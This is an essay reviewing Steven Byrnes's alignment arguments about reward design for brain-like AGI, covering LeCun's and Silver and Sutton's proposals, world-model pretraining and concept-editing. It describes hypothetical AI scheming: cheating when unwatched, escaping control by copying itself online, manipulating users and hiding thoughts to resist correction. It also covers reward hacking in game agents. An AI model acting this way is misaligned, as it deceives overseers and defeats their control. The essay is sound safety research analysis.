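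Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that an agent punished for lying will come to dislike getting caught rather than lying, because developers can punish only the lies they catch. He expects the agent eventually to scheme, acting cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control. If it secretly copied itself onto the internet, it would have a powerful ally outside the laboratory to help it get almost anything it wanted.

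As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for honest work, 3 for cheating successfully and −10 for getting caught. Half of its opportunities to cheat are closely watched, with an 80% chance of detection, and the other half have a 5% chance. Cheating then earns −7.4 on average when the agent is closely watched and 2.35 when it isn't. The average over all opportunities is about −2.5, so an agent that can't tell the two situations apart learns to be honest. An agent that can tell them apart learns to cheat when detection is unlikely.

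Developers could increase the penalty for cheating. At a 5% chance of detection, a penalty above 37 would make cheating worse than honest work, but at 0.1% it would have to be about 2,000. Penalties that large would also make the agent avoid anything an overseer might mistake for cheating. And no penalty will deter a kind of misconduct that developers never detect.

Developers could also set traps, giving the agent what looks like a safe chance to misbehave and punishing it if it does. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times learns which escapes are likely to fail, but he still wants to leave. If a riot leaves the gate open and the guards gone, he will walk out.

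Reinforcement learners can already learn rules with exceptions. A system that plays Pac-Man, for example, can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. An agent could likewise learn "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", even though "follow the rules" is simpler.

A critic in the comments on the post raised a stronger objection, that training rewards an agent for what it does over a limited period, so a bid for power that succeeds only after that period earns no reward. Byrnes replied that a capable planner can want things far beyond the period over which it has received rewards, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The same critic thought that AI assistants could help oversee the agent, and would only need to be good enough to stop it from exploiting them systematically. Byrnes agreed that good assistants might keep the agent from drifting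 too far, and softened that part of his argument. He still expects some small violations to go unpunished and the agent to generalise from them, like a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and then wants to go to outer space.

The argument depends heavily on that comparison. The numbers above explain why an agent would cheat where it had learned that cheating increases its reward. They don't show that an agent rewarded for trivial, unnoticed violations would want to take over the world if it could, and a child's love of heights is weak evidence that it would. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* gives some support to the related worry that, if training is varied enough, reasoning aimed at reward itself can come to dominate even if it was very rare at first. But this is a model of selection and doesn't involve a trained agent. In *Self-dialogue*, an earlier and longer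 version of the argument, Byrnes wrote that the question had long confused him.

Rewards that depend on thoughts could fail in the same way. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity as well as honest conduct. Byrnes partly agreed, and he thinks curiosity makes alignment harder even though it isn't behaviourist. People can also avoid feeling compassion by not thinking about those they have hurt. Rewarding thoughts gives developers a way to discourage misconduct that nobody sees, but they still have to choose the right reward.

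### Why not train a classifier?

A classifier trained on examples of good and bad conduct could fill the gap in the honesty line, but Byrnes expects it to work even worse than having a person give the reward. A capable agent could deceive the person who labels the examples, so it could deceive a classifier trained on those labels. Like a chatbot's reward model, the classifier would be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and reinforcement learning would push the agent to find inputs that get strangely high scores.

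Developers could penalise unfamiliar situations, but Byrnes objects that this would also discourage new ideas. A commenter suggested a more flexible version, in which the reward function estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from its score. A promising but unfamiliar plan would then score badly until the agent had safely learned more about it, perhaps through a small experiment. This answers Byrnes's objection, as long as the uncertainty estimate is reliable in unfamiliar situations.

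If the reward function is written in code, people can read it before the agent exists, work out what it will reward, and argue about its loopholes, which nobody can do with millions of learned weights. Byrnes wants human social instincts described in readable pseudocode for much the same reason.

Readable code can still reward the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent collected points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the race, although the scoring was easy to understand. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that such failures will become common again because programmers have to write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Byrnes's account of compassion also depends on learned predictors, which are a kind of classifier, but the code determines which signals train them and when they may learn, and they work from the agent's own concepts. This is a reasonable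 argument for writing the learning rules by hand, but the reward still depends on learned judgements.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an architecture that resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain in many ways. The agent tries to minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In slides from that year, LeCun (2022) divides the cost into an intrinsic part, which is hard-wired and never changes, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the intrinsic cost as immediate discomfort, which could come from damage to the agent or from breaking a behavioural rule that programmers built in.

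LeCun wanted the system's drives fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This is an advantage for a system that never stops learning, because experience could change the critic's predictions but not the drives that train it. He suggested that the drives might include hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure in being near people and in their joy.

Byrnes answered in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to stop people from controlling its power supply. Curiosity has a similar effect, and developers probably can't leave it out.

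The social drives raise the same problem as the honesty line, because LeCun didn't say how hard-wired code would recognise joy. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain, and that developers would train a classifier on the ratings and then freeze it. An agent with this classifier might give the highest score to a room of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking it for keeping the drip on. It might also discover that videos with certain odd textures score even higher than real people. Byrnes invited LeCun to correct this reading, so the criticism applies to one reading of the proposal.

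The critic could go wrong as well, because it has to judge plans unlike anything the agent has tried. In people, a learned value can overrule the reward that trained it. Many avoid an addictive drug that their reward circuitry would favour, and some opioid addicts take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Taking naltrexone is sensible for the person, but a programmer would see the equivalent in an AI as an agent changing its own reward function. Freezing the intrinsic cost stops ordinary learning from altering it, but a capable agent could still try to edit the code.

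*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture that might deal with these problems. LeCun, by contrast, has publicly compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which engineers achieved by continuous refinement rather than by solving a single problem. Byrnes accepts that refinement works well at present. If an agent does something unwanted, its developers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it wants.

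### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, would let the reward change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, using measurable signals from the world. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward based on what the user wanted. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wanted to get fitter, or on exam results if they wanted to learn Spanish. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust how the network combined the signals.

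This design avoids part of the problem of writing the reward function before learning starts. The programmer needs only signals that sensors can already measure and a way for the user to complain. A mistake in the initial weights need not be permanent, and a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

Byrnes agrees with their forecast about learning from experience but not with their plan for controlling it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent could raise the user's step count by attaching the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could improve the user's Spanish exam results by bribing the examiner. User feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could also force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

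Byrnes's main objection is to the set of rewards that the network can choose from. Suppose it can weight 100 different signals in any combination. If every combination would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. He supports that premise with a handful of examples and a challenge to propose a reward that he can't exploit. This puts the burden of proof on the designers, which is reasonable for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't prove that no combination would work.

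Silver had discussed the problem on a podcast, using the example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He suggested that a system that responded to human distress would change course when people became unhappy, but added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers." He may well be right about agents that people can still correct. Cursor repaired Composer's rewards in roughly this way when the model began avoiding risky edits. The disagreement is about agents that would rather prevent people from complaining than respond to their complaints.

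In a talk, Sutton questioned whether people should fear such agents: "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried." Byrnes replies that Sutton's own chapter predicts future agents' abilities from their algorithms, and that the same reasoning can be applied to what they will want.

### Human instincts outside human society

Byrnes often points to humans as evidence that a suitable reward function exists, since at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He would not copy all human instincts, because that would bring in spite and the pursuit of status. At the end of 2025, he said his biggest concern about the approach was probably that even a careful selection of instincts might not work in an AGI. Human social instincts may produce good conduct only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and has roughly as much power as those around it. These conditions might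 have to hold for as long as the agent runs, not just while it is growing up.

An AGI would probably meet none of the conditions in which human instincts work. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to think 10 to 100 times faster than people. At 100 times human speed, waiting one minute for a person's reply would feel like an hour and 40 minutes. Such an agent might socialize mostly with other AIs, and a drive to be liked could then make it care mainly about their approval. If it also became much more powerful than any person, it would need human friends less. Developers could slow it down and keep it among people, but Byrnes doubts that they could give AGIs anything like the conditions humans have.

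## The case for training the world model first and adding reward later

Designing a reward function in advance is hard largely because the agent starts with no concepts. Developers could get around this by recreating two training stages. The agent would first learn only to predict the world, through self-supervised learning with no reward. Developers would then add a reward that could refer to concepts the agent had formed, such as honesty or harm.

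Delaying the reward would solve only part of the problem, because developers would still have to find the right concept in an unlabelled world model and choose when to attach value to it.

After a first stage without reward, an agent would also have learned only to predict, so it would have no aims and no reason to mislead the people examining it. Developers could save a snapshot at the end of this stage and try different rewards on copies without repeating the first stage. Researchers have already built small systems along these lines, which differ mainly in where their actions come from and what they use instead of reward.

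### A world model trained on random play

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided an agent into three parts. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. Another predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action. A small controller then chose the actions. For a car-racing game, training went as follows:

1. A program drove at random 10,000 times and recorded the frames and its own actions.
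2. The two networks, with about 4.8 million weights between them, learned to compress and predict these recordings. They received no reward.
3. An evolutionary method tried many versions of the controller, which had only 867 weights, and moved towards those that scored best in the game.

The agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The best previously reported score was 838. Without the second network's predictions, the same kind of controller averaged 632 and drove unsteadily. Training with reward had to set only 867 parameters because training without reward had already produced a good description of the road.

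In a second game, based on *Doom*, the agent had to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. This time Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model, which also predicted when the agent would die. Some controllers found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish in mid-air. These tricks exploited errors in the world model and failed in the real game. To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the world model's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature.

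| Temperature | Average steps survived in the world model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Training in the most predictable version of the world model produced an agent that did no better in the real game than one acting at random, which survived about 210 steps. The same danger applies to any reward that developers attach to a learned world model, because the agent looks for plans that score well, and some score well only because the model is wrong about them.

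### Curiosity first, tasks later

Random play can teach a world model only about situations that random play reaches. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds, in which a partly trained agent gets further and records new data to improve the world model. They suggested rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent called Plan2Explore that rewards itself for novelty in a more careful way. A simple reward for prediction errors can trap an agent in front of pure noise, which stays unpredictable forever. Plan2Explore instead trains five small networks to predict the next observation, and its reward is their disagreement. For a single predicted number, this is

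D = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

where K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. If the five networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and D is 10/4, or 2.5. With enough experience of that situation, all five predict roughly the same number and D falls towards zero. This happens even with a coin toss, because every network comes to predict the average of heads and tails. The agent therefore loses interest in noise but keeps seeking out things it can still learn.

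The researchers tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks in which the agent controlled a simulated body from small images. The agent first explored with no task reward. The researchers then supplied a reward function, used it to label the recorded experience, and trained a new controller inside the world model, with no further practice in the environment. The controller performed nearly as well as Dreamer, a leading agent that had received the task rewards throughout, and did better on one hopping task.

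In another test, using a simulated cheetah, Dreamer trained only on running forward. The experience it gathered was about as useful as random exploration for learning to run backward or do flips, while Plan2Explore did well at all four tasks. Reward from the start had narrowed what the world model learned. This is a reason to delay reward even if deception is not a concern, because an agent that learned about the world only through tasks it was rewarded for might have a poor concept of whatever its developers later wanted it to value.

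### Learning from video, with pictures as goals

Exploration takes a lot of time and resources outside a simulator. *Local Motion Matters* (2026) notes that agents that learn a world model from scratch typically need to interact extensively with their environment, which is a reason to pretrain them on unlabelled video. Video is plentiful, but it doesn't record what commands produced the movements it shows.

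Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, dealt with this by training in two steps. The first step used more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, with no actions or rewards. The network learned to predict an abstract representation of hidden parts of each clip. Because it didn't have to predict pixels, it could ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

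The researchers then froze that network and trained another on top of it, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The new network, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned how each movement of the arm would change the representation. The recordings included failed attempts, and training used no labels for the task or its success.

V-JEPA 2-AC still has no reward. Instead, a person supplies a picture of the result they want, and a planner looks for the sequence of actions a that minimises

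E(a) = Σ | ẑᵢ(a) − gᵢ |

where ẑ(a) is the representation that the model predicts after those actions, g is the representation of the goal picture, and the sum runs over all the numbers in a representation. If g were (3, 1), a plan with the predicted result (2, 1) would score 1 and a plan with the result (0, 3) would score 5, so the robot would choose the first plan. It carries out only the first action and then plans again.

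The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arm reached the right position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a system that learned by imitating demonstrations, moved the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. These figures come from ten trials per task in each laboratory. For the moving tasks, the researchers also gave the robot two intermediate pictures, so it had less planning to do.

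Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues scaled up the second step in *RoboJEPA* (2026). They trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on 23 combined datasets, which covered 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions. As they used more computing power, prediction error fell predictably and planning succeeded more often. Robots could now attempt to grasp, lift and move objects given a single picture of the goal. Models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

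A picture of the goal can serve as a reward, with the distance from the picture as the penalty. This works for a goal like a cup on a table, but honesty has no particular appearance that a picture could show. A much more capable planner could also match the picture by holding a photograph in front of the camera. Developers who use goal pictures therefore still have to choose a reward later.

It is also unclear how many of the important concepts a model would learn from video. V-JEPA 2, with a small extra network trained on labelled examples, was used to predict what a cook would do one second later, and the right action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. The model has some knowledge of what people do, but nobody has shown that such training produces a usable concept of harm or consent.

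### Dreamer 4 puts imitation between the stages

Finding a diamond in the game *Minecraft* takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent Dreamer 3 learned to do it from scratch by playing, without human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3's learning depended mostly on predicting the world and much less on reward, and suggests that later versions might pretrain on data without rewards.

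Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took up that suggestion with Dreamer 4, which never plays the real game during training. It learns from 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid human players, in three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the video, using the players' recorded actions. There is no reward.
2. The same network learns to predict what the players did and when they succeeded, for 20 different tasks. The rewards come from a log of game events that accompanies the recordings.
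3. The agent practises inside the world model. Reinforcement learning improves its controller against the predicted rewards, while the world model stays frozen.

In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. A general vision-language model trained to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which imitated about 100 times as much play, seldom got further than making sticks.

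Two design choices kept the agent's knowledge separate from its goals. The world model's predictions could not use information about the current task, so they depended on what the agent did, not on what it was trying to do. The researchers also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, since training it on a selection of successful ones would have made its predictions too optimistic.

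Of these systems, Dreamer 4 is the closest to a language model, because in its second phase it learns a stock of human-like behaviours by imitating human players. In the third phase, a KL penalty keeps the controller close to a frozen copy of the imitator, just as feedback training keeps a chatbot close to its reference model. A brain-like AGI would lack both the human-like behaviours and the frozen reference model. Dreamer 4 gets them from human demonstrations, and its world model alone would not have supplied either.

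| System | Data for the world model | Who or what chose the actions | What supplied the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's car racer | 10,000 drives | A random program | The game score |
| Plan2Explore | Its own exploration | A curiosity reward | Task rewards added afterwards |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours of video, then under 62 hours of robot data | People operating the arm | Goal pictures |
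| RoboJEPA | A frozen video network, then 6,692 hours of robot activity | People and existing robot controllers | One goal picture |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of *Minecraft* | Human players | Imitation and logged game events |

### Prediction alone gives an agent no aims

In every one of these systems, the aim came from outside the world model. This fits Byrnes's point that MuZero with a constant reward of zero would act at random forever. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* extends the argument to the brain. Without the brain's innate steering part, he says, the cortex could learn only facts, and no set of facts implies what anyone ought to do. This last principle is Hume's law, which Byrnes accepts while acknowledging that some people don't. He also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, much as others control aggression.

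If he is right, a long first stage would let programmers write a reward that refers to honesty as well as battery charge, but it would not make the agent any kinder, because its motives would still depend on what they wrote. The agent would also understand people very well by the time it started to want anything. That understanding would be useful if the reward were right, but if the reward were wrong, it would enable the agent to deceive people almost as soon as it had a reason to.

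### Why some reward has to come early

An agent also has to learn what its own actions do. Hafner and colleagues measured how much data this takes by training a model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplying the players' actions for only some of those hours. They scored its predictions on two measures of image similarity, where 0% meant no better than a model trained without actions and 100% meant as good as one trained with all of them. Ten hours of actions gave 53% on one measure and 75% on the other, and 100 hours gave 85% and 100%. When the actions came only from the game's main world, the model still reached 76% and 80% in two very different worlds whose training video came without actions.

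So a model may need very little action data once it has learned from enough video. V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of robot data also suggest this. But in both cases the data came from skilled people. The players wanted diamonds and the robot operators wanted to pick things up, so they had already done the exploring for the model. A brain-like AGI would also have to learn which thoughts to pursue, and no recording of a person contains those choices.

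An agent with no demonstrations to learn from needs its own drive to explore. In Plan2Explore, that drive is a reward, though it isn't tied to any particular task. So the strict version of the proposal, with no reward in the first stage, looks feasible only for an agent that watches passively or learns from other people's demonstrations. A weaker version would use curiosity as the only early reward and add the rest later.

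Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder, so developers would want to prevent it from shaping what the agent ends up wanting. Plan2Explore offers a simple way to do this, by keeping the world model, discarding the controller that learned to seek novelty, and training a new one for each task. A brain-like AGI would lose much more if its value function were discarded, because that function also determines which thoughts it keeps. It could lose learned habits of thinking, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking a calculation.

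If the developers kept the value function, the agent would already want things when the new reward arrived. It might prefer to keep exploring, which could give it a reason to hide its thoughts. The weaker version of the proposal would then lose one of its main attractions. Exploration is also risky because a curious agent has to try things whose results it can't predict. Hafner and colleagues chose to work from recordings partly because letting a half-trained robot act in the real world is often unsafe.

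### When the world model outgrows the reward

Before they pursue goals, Dreamer 4 and the two robot systems freeze part of what they have learned. This keeps the representation stable, so whatever the developers attached to it continues to work. A brain-like AGI would keep changing its representation.

Suppose an agent's concept of honesty appears as the first number in a list, and the reward is equal to that number. If the agent reorganises its ideas about conversation over the next year and the first number comes to stand for politeness, the unchanged reward code will reward politeness. Hafner and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. Letting the whole network learn during the third phase improved results slightly, but they had to train on prediction, imitation and reward together to stop those functions from decaying.

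Permanently freezing the world model would cause other failures. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which improves robot controllers by reinforcement learning inside a world model. It feeds each improved controller's experience back into the model, because a fixed model fails most often in the situations that a changed controller reaches. An agent that invented new technologies would reach situations much less like its original training data than these controllers do.

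The two stages might not stay fully separate. For difficult tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed training the world model to predict the agent's own actions, so that it would absorb skills the controller had already learned, such as walking. The world model would then contain habits that reward had produced, as well as facts about the world.

Developers could keep retraining the connection between concept and reward on fresh labelled examples, much as Dreamer 4 can keep rehearsing its rewards. This should work as long as people can label the examples correctly, but it would become less reliable once the agent made distinctions the labellers didn't understand.

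### Whether evolution pretrains the cortex

If the human brain had a stage like this, it would be some evidence that the approach can work. Some researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that a baby's cortex, like a pretrained network, can already do useful things at birth and is then refined by experience. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold an older, related view that the mind comes with specialised innate parts. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes lists them as opponents of his hypothesis, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as a kind of probabilistic program. He calls his summary of the camps a caricature.

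Whether the cortex learns from scratch matters for alignment because of the address problem. If evolution placed some concepts in predictable locations in the cortex, innate reward circuits could connect to them directly. If the cortex learns from scratch, those circuits need another way to respond to concepts, such as the crude detectors and learned predictors that Byrnes proposes.

Supporters of innate structure point to abilities that are specialised or appear very early. Cosmides and Tooby found that people do much better at a logic puzzle when it involves catching someone who breaks a social rule. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals can do so much so soon after birth that most of it must come from the genome. Two well-known books on child development report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues.

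Byrnes agrees that animals have many innate abilities, but he thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus can account for them. He complains that Zador's paper treats the brain as a single unit, without addressing whether the cortex might be different. The tongue experiments have been controversial for decades, because newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, besides anything it learned in the womb. The logic puzzle is also weak evidence, because adults have spent their whole lives among people who break rules.

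Byrnes's own evidence begins with the fairly uniform structure of the cortex. The older kind of cortex has three layers and the newer kind usually has six, but intermediate forms exist. He argues that changing the settings of one learning algorithm could produce this gradual variation, but two unrelated algorithms could not.

A more specific argument concerns tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. The genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so it could hardly specify every connection. Genetically identical fruit flies also differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the result can't use it until they have learned what it means.

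This is good evidence about the cerebellum and part of the hippocampus. It is weaker for the rest of the cortex, where only some areas have such cells. Random wiring at the input also wouldn't rule out innate structure further on. Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes from having assumed for years that the cortex learns from scratch, and finding that this helped him explain a wide range of facts about psychology. That may be a good reason for him to believe it, but other people can't easily check it.

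Few neuroscientists have joined the argument. Besides O'Reilly, Byrnes's allies include George Ellis and Mark Solms, whose 2017 book divides the brain along nearly the same line as Byrnes does. When Byrnes asked a veteran of the field for a current review of the evidence, the veteran recommended a book from 25 years earlier. In the 1990s, people had apparently grown tired of the nature-nurture debate.

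Evolutionary pretraining, even if real, would be an odd precedent for a training stage without reward. Evolution selects for whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, so any concepts it had built into the cortex would be there because they helped with that. This is more like a very long round of training on outcomes than like learning to predict video.

### Infancy as a first stage

Infancy looks more promising. Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's movements and gains control only gradually, over the first year and beyond. If they are right, the cortex may spend months mainly learning to predict while the brainstem moves the body. V-JEPA 2-AC learned in a similar way, from a robot arm that somebody else was operating. The baby's cortex would have the advantage of receiving both sights and the movements that go with them.

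But reward is present from the start. A newborn feels hunger, pain and comfort, and innate circuits turn its eyes towards faces. If a baby's value function is learning throughout this period, the baby is forming likes and dislikes at the same time as concepts. Babies may therefore learn to predict the world before they learn to control their actions, but with reward present all along. Byrnes allows that the brain's learning rates can change during development, so some parts could learn earlier than others, but the brain still has drives throughout.

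Puberty is a clearer case of a reward that arrives late. Sexual attraction develops after a child has spent ten years or more learning about people, so the relevant concepts already exist. The genome still contains no record of where a particular teenager's brain stores them, and on Byrnes's account it would again have to rely on innate detectors. An AGI's programmers would have one advantage over the genome, because they could stop the system and search its world model for the concept they wanted.

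## Can a learned concept be found and made into a goal?

In 2023, Byrnes proposed that developers might stop an agent, search its world model for a concept, and make the agent want it. The agent would first learn until it understands people and language. By then it must have some concept of human flourishing, because it has to know what people mean by those words. The developers would then find the neurons that represent the concept and edit the value function to give it an extremely high valence. Of the proposals for brain-like AGI, this is the closest to a separate alignment stage, because developers do it once, to a system that is already competent. It also works without the agent having already acted well, whereas rewarding good actions requires the agent to take them first.

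Byrnes called the plan mediocre. He would have suggested it if someone had published a working algorithm for brain-like AGI the next day, but he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

### How someone could come to love the moon

Byrnes explains the mechanism by asking you to imagine that the person you admire most says the moon is the best thing there is, and you start to love it too. You gaze at it, collect moon-themed trading cards, perhaps volunteer as an astronaut, and would fiercely oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. These choices all follow from one concept gaining a high valence, and nobody taught you any of them.

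As a simple model, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average over its parts:

v(T) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the valence of part i and wᵢ is its share of the thought, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose "moon" makes up half of the thought of hanging up a moon poster, and the other parts have a valence of zero. If "moon" has a valence of 0.1, the thought's valence is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the valence of "moon" rises to 10, the thought's valence rises to 5. Suppose the thought of lunch has a valence of 1. Before the change, even a thought entirely about the moon would have had a lower valence than lunch. Afterwards, any thought that is more than one-tenth "moon" has a higher valence than lunch, as long as its other parts are neutral.

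This model has an obvious flaw, because the thought of blowing up the moon also contains the moon. Byrnes is unsure of the details, but he suggests that such a thought has two steps, with the moon present in the first and absent in the second, and that the brain responds to the change. In the temporal-difference formula, moving from a state worth 5 to one worth 0, with no reward, gives an error of −5.

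It is also unclear what valuing a concept would lead an agent to do. Actions and states of the world can be good, but Byrnes admits that it hardly makes sense to call the moon itself good. Someone who loves the moon might train as an astronaut or collect cards. Similarly, an agent that loved human flourishing might help people live well, or it might mostly enjoy reading about people who did. It might also push the concept to an extreme. Byrnes imagines an agent that stops society from ever changing, because change would make the world fit its concept less well, or one that replaces people with an endless game of *The Sims*.

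### Finding the right neurons

Byrnes's simplest method for finding a concept is to let the agent watch YouTube and record which neurons are active when somebody says "human flourishing". He concedes that this could pick out the wrong concept, because those neurons might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a YouTube video. If that concept were made into a goal, the agent would want more of that instead of human flourishing.

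Developers could separate these possibilities by varying what the agent sees and hears. Neurons for flourishing should respond to a silent film of a thriving town but not to someone reading the phrase aloud from a dictionary, and neurons for the phrase should do the opposite. Byrnes proposes checking when the neurons are active and what they connect to, but such checks rule out only the alternatives someone has thought of. Neurons that responded to the film but not the reading might still represent smiling people, or the kind of life that people like to film.

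Seth Herd describes a more direct version, in which developers ask the agent to think about human flourishing, freeze the agent, and raise the valence of whatever is active. The agent might also be thinking about the request and the person who made it. Having different people make the request in different words would help to isolate the activity that stays the same each time.

The agent also has to understand that the real world is real and videos are not. Byrnes thinks this might require some training in a robot body, which could put a careful developer behind its competitors.

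Byrnes doesn't expect the agent to cheat by changing its own beliefs. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't try to convince himself that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon, because he would judge that plan by his present values, and he cares about the real moon. A commenter replied that people often fool themselves this way, and gave the example of bodybuilders who inject synthol to make their muscles look bigger. If someone knows the moon only as a white disc in the sky, a paper disc would satisfy him. Byrnes answered that those bodybuilders may just want huge arms, and that people can care about things they will never see. He is right that people can, but the agent's present values protect the goal only if its concept distinguishes the real thing from the imitation, so his argument depends on the developers having found the right concept.

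The concept also needs to be a single unit in the world model, tied to situations that the agent can recognise, so Byrnes preferred flourishing to "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He had no idea what extrapolated volition would look like in practice, and the closest things to it in his own mind were philosophical blog posts.

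### Why "I am being helpful" is harder to find

Many developers would rather have an agent that wants to be helpful and accepts correction. Showing the agent a video of Alice helping Bob would let them find its concept of people helping each other, but they want the agent itself to help. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. For example, developers want an agent that dislikes deceiving people, but one that dislikes all deception might seize control to stop people from lying to each other.

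To find the neurons for "I am being helpful", developers would have to identify a time when the agent was sincerely helpful. An agent that was only pretending would behave the same way, so developers might instead give a high valence to "I am making them think I'm helpful". Better tools might show how the agent represents itself, which would let developers combine that representation with the concept of helping. People seem to do something similar without effort, as when someone notices all her friends are wearing green lipstick and wants to wear it too. Byrnes hopes research on social instincts will explain how they do this.

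*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes another difficulty, which better tools would not solve. A helpful agent shouldn't manipulate people, but Byrnes has found no sound definition of manipulation. Even true information can change what a person wants. According to Byrnes, people distinguish advice from manipulation partly by whose free will they think caused the decision and partly by whether they like the result. He thinks this notion of free will is scientifically wrong. The better an agent could predict people, the less sense it would make to ask whether a decision was really theirs.

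Developers could try to build an agent that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes rejects this because he wants AGIs to explain new and difficult ideas, and he thinks an agent can't do that well unless it cares whether the listener understands. What people believe also affects what they want, so even a perfectly located concept of helpfulness might have no clear boundary for the agent to respect.

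### The time between understanding and resistance

The developers have to make the edit after the agent understands flourishing but before it can stop them. Byrnes hopes this understanding comes long before the agent is able and willing to make backup copies of itself or disguise its thoughts. Running the agent in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) or starting with a stage of pure prediction could lengthen the gap.

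Herd thinks developers could probably find such a gap, because deep networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable rate. Weekly snapshots would make this easier, because developers could run the same tests for the concept on each one and edit the earliest that passed.

But the agent may already resist the edit by the time it understands flourishing. To understand flourishing, it has to know a lot about what people want and believe, and it would need the same knowledge to deceive them. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* compares a capable planner preparing for human intervention to someone packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. If the agent had learned with a curiosity reward, it might already want things that the edit would take away. The earliest copy to pass the tests might also have only a child's idea of flourishing, and waiting for a copy that understands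 it better would make the edit riskier.

### What happens to everything else the agent wanted

To be safe, Byrnes suggests setting the valence of everything except human flourishing to zero. An agent edited this way might let its battery run down, because recharging would no longer appeal to it. In principle, it could work out that recharging would let it do more for flourishing later, and that larger thought would have a positive valence. But no real agent can repeat this reasoning for every useful step. Byrnes thinks the brain stores the results as valence, so that keeping a to-do list comes to seem worthwhile in itself. He would therefore let the old valences fade gradually while the learning algorithm gave new value to whatever served flourishing.

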